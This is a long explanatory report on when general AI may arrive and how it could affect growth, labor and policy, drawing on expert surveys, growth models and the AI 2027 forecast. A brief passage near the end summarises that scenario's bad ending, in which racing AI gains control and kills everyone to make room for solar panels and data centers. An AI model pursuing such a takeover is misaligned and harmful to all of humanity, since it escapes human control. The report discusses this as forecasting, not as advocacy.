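# How general AI could change the economy and society, and how soon

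## What general AI means and how economic change is measured

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work. A related term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its design. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters disagree widely about when either will arrive and what would follow.

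*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) shows how widely forecasts vary. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thought AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything in perhaps two or three years. The economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century. These forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same name for different events.

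### Three definitions of the milestone

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of specialists and people with strong forecasting records, sets the most demanding standard of quality. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The median expert forecast was that a system would meet this standard in 2050, assuming that one does so this century.

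Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, used a different milestone, the full automation of remote work. This covers everything people do for pay on a computer from home. In the United States, such jobs account for about 46 percent of wages, and labor income is about 60 percent of GDP, so this work makes up roughly 28 percent of the economy. In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that the milestone was about 20 years away.

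Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, defined AGI much more broadly, as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. This definition doesn't exclude physical work, so forecasters who use it have to consider robots that can wire a house or nurse a patient.

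The cost clauses in these definitions matter. Suppose an AI accountant costs $250 for work that a human does for $50. That price is within the Forecasting Research Institute's limit but five times Schukraft and Favaloro's, and few firms would pay it. The price of computing fell by an average of about 30 percent a year over the past decade, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). At that pace, a fivefold gap would take four and a half years to close, unless better software closed it sooner. The rent on one older AI chip rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, so the pace may not hold.

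Requiring physical skills can shift a forecast date by more than that. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition that forecasters use on the prediction site Metaculus because it includes general robotic ability, where progress lags, and leaves out long projects and original scientific insight. A system could fail that test because of poor robotic skills, or pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

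The best evidence that wording alone can move a forecast by decades comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some of them when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, but they suspected a framing effect and noted that the people asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

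Differences in definition do not fully explain why forecasts disagree, though. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median in November 2023 for AI able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 2027. Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect a similar milestone, a "drop-in remote worker", around 2045, which is 18 years later.

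### Capability, diffusion and effect

The question of how soon AI will change the economy contains three others. The first is when systems will exist that can do the work. The second is how fast firms, professions and households will adopt them, which economists call diffusion. The third is how their use will affect output and the institutions that societies have built around human labor.

Some definitions concern capability alone. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities such as reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57 percent overall and zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. Grace and colleagues likewise told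 respondents to ignore adoption. Erdil, by contrast, dates a milestone partly by sales, counting remote work as automated when the world spends around $20 trillion a year on AI, a rough estimate of what it now pays remote workers.

In December 2026 AI is extremely good at work that a computer can check and much weaker at work that calls for judgment. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify each step (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*), and two independent groups confirmed it (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). Wiblin noted that by July the best models often finished software tasks that take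 a professional 12 to 24 hours. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the testing organization METR, reported further gains. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Performance on freelance work falls in between. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real project, such as a video or an architectural drawing, at least as well as a paid professional (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of 240 projects when the index began and 16.1 percent by July 2026 (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*).

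Even a very high score on such tests would not show that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the test projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained, which most jobs are not. Wiblin gives the example of a café in Stockholm managed by an AI. The system hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them, and in two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. As long as a person has to catch mistakes like the egg order, the result is closer to augmentation (AI helping a worker) than to automation (AI doing the task instead).

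How fast AI spreads through the economy depends on the supply of chips as well as on how firms organize their work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, since updated), a review of growth models, estimates that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The world has about that many human researchers now, but it has more than three billion workers. The stock of chips has doubled roughly every ten months. If that continued, it would take another five and a half years to have enough chips for a billion virtual workers. Firms would also have to reorganize around the new tools, as factories did over decades around the electric motor.

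### Growth rates and levels

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists remove inflation to get real GDP, and divide by population to compare living standards. Growth compounds, so output growing at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 20 years (today = 1) |
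|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.5 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 5 | 16 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 190 |

The top row is close to the long-run growth rate of output per person in rich countries. Writers on AI usually reserve "explosive growth" for rates like the one in the bottom row, 30 percent a year or more.

AI could raise the level of output once or raise the growth rate permanently. Suppose AI makes an economy 10 percent larger over ten years than it would otherwise have been and then has no further effect. Annual growth is about one percentage point higher for the decade and then drops back, while the extra 10 percent of output remains. During those ten years, the figures look like the start of a lasting acceleration, so a year of high growth isn't enough to show which kind of change is happening.

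### Productivity and the labor share

Output can grow because a country has more workers, because it has more machines and buildings, or because it uses both better. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the last of these. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they subtract. If labor receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, then

TFP growth = output growth − 0.4 × capital growth − 0.6 × labor growth.

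If output grows by 2.5 percent, capital by 3 percent and hours of work by 0.5 percent, TFP growth is 2.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 1 percent. A country that builds many data centers can raise its output per worker without raising TFP, because each worker has more capital. And since TFP is calculated as a remainder, any error in measuring the other quantities causes an error in TFP.

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Erdil puts it at about 60 percent in the United States, though narrower measures that leave out the self-employed are lower. Both the labor share and the growth rate have stayed roughly constant for most of the industrial era, and economists call these two regularities Kaldor facts. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines could replace labor across all production, growth would jump and the labor share would fall toward zero.

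Total pay can rise even when labor's share of output falls. If output quadruples while labor's share drops from 60 to 30 percent, total pay doubles. Owners of capital gain far more, which is a separate political problem.

### How a bottleneck limits growth

A bottleneck is a task that nobody can yet automate and that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms can replace one task with another. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in a task's relative price leads firms to use only about 5 percent more of it relative to other tasks.

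Take an economy with two tasks of equal weight, handling information (*A*) and caring for people (*B*), and an elasticity of 0.5. Output is

*Y* = 2 / (1/*A* + 1/*B*).

Half the workers do each task, and each half supplies one unit, so output is 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. If AI makes information handling free and unlimited, the term 1/*A* shrinks to zero and output rises to 2, but half the workforce has nothing to do. If all of them become carers, *B* rises to 2 and output rises to 4.

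After that, only more carers or more productive ones can raise output, because 1/*A* is already zero and better information-handling AI adds nothing more. The second doubling also depended entirely on people changing occupation, which in a real economy takes retraining, moving house and time. If the elasticity were above 1, output would have no ceiling, because unlimited information could substitute for care. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labor as a whole is no higher than 1 today.

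Bottlenecks don't always keep growth modest. In Trammell and Korinek's version with many equal tasks, output can reach 1/*s*² times its starting level, where *s* is the share of tasks that still need people. This assumes the same elasticity, plentiful machines, and that every freed worker moves to the remaining tasks. Automating half the tasks gives the factor of 4 above, automating 90 percent gives 100, and automating 99 percent gives 10,000. Growth depends on how fast *s* shrinks, and people who accept the same equation can disagree about that speed. If *s* halves every 70 years, output grows by about 2 percent a year. If it halves every five years, and there are enough machines to do the work, output grows by about 32 percent a year.

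### The Industrial Revolution as a yardstick

Trammell and Korinek define "transformative AI" technically as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. More commonly, the term is defined loosely by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Output per person had barely grown over the long run anywhere before then, but growth of around 2 percent a year became normal in the countries that industrialized. Trammell and Korinek stress that such steady growth is recent, and they see no reason to assume that the rate cannot jump again.

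The Industrial Revolution changed Britain slowly by the standards of current AI forecasts. Output per person grew by well under 1 percent a year in the first decades, and a worker in 1800 might have noticed the new mills but no rise in pay. Social changes took even longer. By 1851, more than half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. Factory hours were very long at first, and in 1847 Parliament limited them to ten a day for women and young people. School became compulsory for young children in England and Wales in 1880. Historians dispute how much industrialization caused these changes and how much reformers won by other means. They have the same dispute about the vote, which British women gained on equal terms with men in 1928, more than 140 years after the first cotton mill ran on steam.

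## When experts expect general AI and what economists expect it to do

Experts who answer regular surveys mostly expect general AI around the middle of the century. Some leaders of the companies building it say it is two or three years away. Economists expect that even AI better than people at most tasks, including physical ones, would raise US growth by only about one percentage point.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

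Every month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, using the strict definition described earlier. The median expert put it at 80 percent. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

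The chance of AGI reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, not in 2050, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

The panel expects AI to matter a great deal before then. Another question used forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity a "technology of the century" (8) and agriculture a "technology of the millennium" (9), while the rise of humans is at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24 percent at level 9 and 11 percent at level 10. The last two add up to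 a 35 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, higher than the chance the experts give to AGI by about the same date. Many seem to think AI could transform society without meeting the strict definition of AGI.

These answers had risen since the institute first asked the question in summer 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 percent. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". But while 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one level.

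Forecasts changed more in earlier surveys of AI researchers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the date by which researchers gave a 50 percent chance of automating every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Forecasts that shift by 13 or 48 years in one year are weak evidence for any particular date, although they show that researchers were coming to expect automation sooner.

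### A forecast that events may already have overtaken

Another of the panel's forecasts can be checked much sooner. The testing organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a software task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a human expert needs for the task. The median expert on the panel expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037.

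When the survey opened, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That was most of the increase experts had expected over eight months.

Models may have reached eight hours within the year, but the evidence is indirect. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the horizon implied by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, with the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time inside AI companies. Those tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. The implied horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, or roughly nine hours and six hours. If these implied horizons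 are right, models in 2026 have reached or nearly reached what the median expert expected in 2030.

METR has found it hard to measure horizons this long directly. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest problems in the test, which left METR with little to set an upper limit. Even people close to these tests underestimated the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that a January forecast of a 24-hour horizon at 50 percent success by the end of the year already seemed much too low by early March.

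Naam draws the opposite lesson from the same comparison. If models reliably complete only nine or 16 minutes' worth of real research work, a benchmark result of several hours is weak evidence of when they could replace a researcher. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. But that would explain at most a tenfold gap, and these gaps are three or four times that size. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

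So the panel probably underestimated progress on software benchmarks by several years. Its AGI forecast may not be off by as much, because its definition of AGI covers every kind of office work, most of which looks more like Epoch's tasks than METR's.

### Nearer dates from the laboratories

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has shortened his AGI forecast in under a year. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested around 2030. In October he said two to three years, telling an interviewer, "I'm updating nearer and nearer" (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Part of his growing confidence comes from AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

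Hassabis had set out a very strict definition of AGI at Davos in January, so a looser definition seems unlikely to explain such a shift. He required all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to find a theory like general relativity or invent a new genre of art, as well as physical skills. Marcus (2026) quotes this at length in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, sides with the slower forecast Hassabis gave at Davos, and does not expect AGI this decade. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November doesn't settle the matter, because Hassabis had said that solving a known problem is much easier than posing a great new one. In April he also listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved.

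Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements in science and music. He gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and says full AGI would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Under the test he proposes for minimal AGI, a system would have to pass a full set of ordinary cognitive tasks, and teams of people with complete access to it would have to search for months without finding a weakness. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg was still comfortable with the 2028 forecast in September 2026. He also thought it premature to say that AGI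 already existed, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done.

| Forecaster | Asked in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task done better and more cheaply by machines | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if this century |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |
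| Legg | September 2026 | Cognitive tasks that most people do | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The dates a few executives give could reflect their personalities. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and the US public mostly the same questions. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, with responses weighted to represent the country, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff. By 2030, 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39 percent of the public. In a further poll of 7,613 adults in September, 44 percent expected this, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

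Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a skilled professional would. They disagreed more about the near future. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that nine in ten staff thought AI would manage such a study by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 percent of the public thought AI would never do it, while at most 2 percent of staff thought so.

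Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their current work by 2030, while US workers expected it to be able to do 28 percent of theirs. Most staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12 percent by then, while most workers expected 8 percent or less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Yet 95 percent of staff thought Anthropic would employ more people within a year.

Anthropic used an economic model to calculate the 2030 growth rate implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for its staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves on a task explained more of this gap than anything else, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Of the staff, 59 percent said that a task suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work.

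The model calculates growth of 5.4 percent, about double the recent rate, from people's views on AI and Anthropic's assumptions. Few members of the public would volunteer that forecast themselves.

### Why the dates differ so much

The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. Legg's minimal AGI has to do what most people can do, which is easier than beating nine professionals in ten at their own jobs, as the panel's version must. If minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034, closer to the panel's 2050. But Hassabis's date is some 20 years earlier than the panel's even though his standard is at least as strict, so definitions can't explain that gap.

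People in laboratories also have better information. They use models that the public has not seen, and METR recently studied, inside Anthropic, how much these models speed up the company's research. It estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted, and says the findings moved many people toward earlier dates. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The panelists who answered in April and May did not have this evidence, which is open to dispute. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration.

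TecnoAndroid makes a good objection to the idea that inside information explains the gap between staff and the public. If it did, the two groups should disagree about what AI can do today, and they mostly don't. But I think inside information could still explain the gap, because staff have watched several generations of models arrive, which teaches them more about how fast AI is improving than about what it can do now.

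Selection also matters, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job building it, and those who doubt it are more likely to leave. In the Anthropic survey, US workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33 percent of their work by 2030, and the regular AI users among them expected 40 percent. Even that is far below the staff's 75 percent, so a large gap remains when occupation and experience with AI are roughly similar. Better tools and larger budgets for using them may explain some of the gap, and a shared outlook within the company probably explains some too.

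The companies also have a commercial interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Anthropic sells Claude, and investors value AI companies largely on what they expect future models to do. Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. But commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, since the independent forecasters of the AI Futures Project also expect AGI within years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, describes wide differences between AI experts and the public over jobs and the economy, so the gap between insiders and outsiders isn't limited to one company's poll.

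### What economists expect AI to do

Even if AGI arrives early, the economy may not grow fast. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated AI progress from its economic effects by asking people to forecast the economy under different rates of progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

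Each person assigned probabilities to three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
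- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not firms were using it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent. Much of what the slow scenario describes for software has already happened, since the best models were often finishing day-long tasks by July 2026, but robots are further behind.

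The table gives the economists' median forecasts. "Expected" means their overall forecast, taking all three possibilities into account. Growth rates are averages over the five years before the date shown.

| | Recent | 2030, expected | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, expected | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
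| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labor share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Economists expect it to fall to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Some of that fall would happen anyway as the population ages, so Karger and colleagues compared that forecast with the one for slow progress, which is 59.2 percent. The difference is equivalent to roughly 10 million jobs.

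With rapid progress, an extra percentage point of growth would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. Growth of 3.5 percent would still be lower than the average of about 4 percent between 1951 and 1973, and far below the 30 percent that some growth theorists discuss. AI specialists in the same survey expected 5.3 percent by 2050 with rapid progress, also well short of 30 percent.

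The last row of the table shows that economists expect AI to assist with less than a quarter of working hours in 2030, even if by then it could do most work as well and as cheaply as people. They most often gave slow adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth, but also mentioned aging, trade wars and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. In the bottleneck model described earlier, output grows by 3.5 percent a year if the share of tasks that need people halves every 40 years. Economists who forecast that rate for a world of rapid progress must therefore expect firms to automate tasks long after machines can do them, or expect something else to hold output back.

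The fifth of forecasters who predicted the highest growth expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an aging population and political trouble, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

The medians may be unreliable. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group chosen for eminence, such as Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the historical charts shown beside the questions may have drawn forecasts toward past growth rates.

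### Whether economists disagree about AI or about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this on their own respondents. They began with the spread of all the growth forecasts taken together, measured by the variance, and divided it with a standard identity:

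total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages.

They then split each part into the uncertainty that individual economists expressed and the differences between economists. The shares for growth up to 2030 were as follows.

| | Individual uncertainty | Differences between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

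The 16.1 percent reflects disagreement about what happens to the economy at a given level of AI progress, and the 0.3 percent reflects disagreement about the progress itself. For labor force participation in 2050, the corresponding figures are 39.7 percent and 0.2 percent. In both cases, the largest part is each economist's own uncertainty. Most could not say with any confidence what capable AI would do, and their typical 80 percent range for growth in 2050 with rapid AI progress ran from 1 to 7 percent.

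The figure for AI progress is so small partly because these economists expect progress to have small effects. An economist at the lower quartile gave rapid progress a 7 percent chance, and one at the upper quartile gave it 20 percent. That difference changes the overall growth forecast by little more than a tenth of a point if rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, but it would change the forecast by more than two points if rapid progress brought growth of 20 percent. The result therefore describes disagreement among economists who mostly expect modest effects, and Cunningham could still be right about the wider argument between economists and AI laboratories.

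Economists could also interpret the same scenario differently. Two economists could both assume rapid progress, but one might imagine excellent software with clumsy robots and the other might imagine both working well. The calculation would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small because the written explanations show that most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software than in robotics. A separate LEAP survey in February 2026 supports this view. Its respondents thought rapid progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were little different.

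The Anthropic survey seems to support the opposite conclusion, since staff and the public linked AI's effect on their own jobs to unemployment in much the same way. But neither group consisted of economists. Anthropic also calculated growth by running everyone's answers through a single model, so differences in how people think the economy works could not affect the result.

Anthropic's own leaders disagree about AI's effects despite having access to the same models. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, found no sign of this in the data and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'*. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told NPR that he expects the technology to improve very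 fast but spread more slowly than people think (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026).

### Retraining, basic income and job guarantees

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies, each with a stated cost and source of funds. Economists liked retraining best, with 72 percent in favor. The proposal would give displaced workers in industries at high risk of automation up to $25,000 a year for two years, paid for by a small payroll tax. Economists thought it would raise labor force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by a full point if AI progressed rapidly.

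Thirty-seven percent of the economists supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, funded by a 15 percent tax on goods and services, and 38 percent opposed it. Among the public, 48 percent were in favor and 30 percent against. The median economist expected the policy to have no effect on growth and to lower labor force participation by two percentage points, because some people would choose not to work.

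Economists and the public differed most over a guaranteed federal job paying at least $15 an hour, which 14 percent of economists and 57 percent of the public supported. Economists nevertheless expected it to raise labor force participation more than any other policy, by one percentage point in their overall forecast and two if AI progressed rapidly, so they evidently objected to it for other reasons. By contrast, 62 percent of economists supported more generous unemployment insurance, although their median forecast was that it would change neither growth nor participation. Some valued it as a way to keep society stable.

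The public's overall forecasts for growth and participation were close to the economists', so different expectations about the economy explain little of this difference. The two groups seem to want different things from policy. Karger and colleagues asked about support for policies without specifying how fast AI would progress, so the answers don't show what economists would favor if machines could do most work. Several economists wrote that, with rapid progress, AI might take over tasks faster than people could retrain.

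## AI 2027 and its revisions, a forecast of change within years

Surveys collect predicted dates but mostly don't explain how AI would go from writing software to transforming an economy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on April 3, 2025, is the best-known attempt to describe the steps. It presented a detailed scenario and predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

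Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, had left OpenAI the year before it was published. He was known for an earlier forecast of the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that forecast as accurate enough to almost pass for a history.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. OpenBrain first builds AI that can do all of the company's programming. This speeds up its research, since much of AI research is writing code and running experiments. AI then learns the rest of the job, including how to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste. From then on, AI does the research that improves AI, and the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at all mental work) within 2027. Rapid economic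 change comes last, as superintelligent systems design robots and run the factories that build more of them.

In AI 2027, this chain of events fits into a single year only because AI speeds up AI research. If AI makes research ten times faster, one year brings what would otherwise have taken a decade, and the better AI that results can speed up research again.

The scenario has two endings. In one, the company slows down and people stay in control. In the other, it races on, and AI eventually kills everyone to make room for more solar panels and data centers.

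The year 2027 was only the single most likely one, though many readers took it as the predicted date. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland, who has an outstanding forecasting record, had a median in the early 2030s. Their medians were later than the most likely year because both thought progress could be much slower but not much faster.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

When Kokotajlo mentioned longer dates in November 2025, critics treated it as an admission. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that US policy was based on an idea unsupported by sound analysis.

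On December 31 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo had founded to produce the scenario, released a new model. Its main milestone is the automated coder, AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The dates moved mainly because the new model used more cautious estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers. The earlier model had assumed a considerable speedup, which made every later milestone arrive sooner. Kokotajlo also thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

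The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on April 2, moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder became mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. The forecasts changed partly because METR's time horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as the forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder needed to complete 80 percent of the time from three years to one.

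By a rough calculation, these estimates can shift the forecast by about two years. The longest 80 percent horizon that April was about 1.5 hours. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, would take 12 doublings, which at 5.5 months each would end in late 2031. Reaching one working year would take 10.4 doublings, which at four months each would end in autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's date is earlier still because he expects each doubling to take less time than the one before.

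That last assumption is controversial. The forecasters argue that AI able to outperform people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually become faster than exponential. A physicist commenting on the December model replied that no engineer does more than about ten years of programming in a career, so an AI with a horizon that long would already be superhuman, and ordinary exponential growth could get it there.

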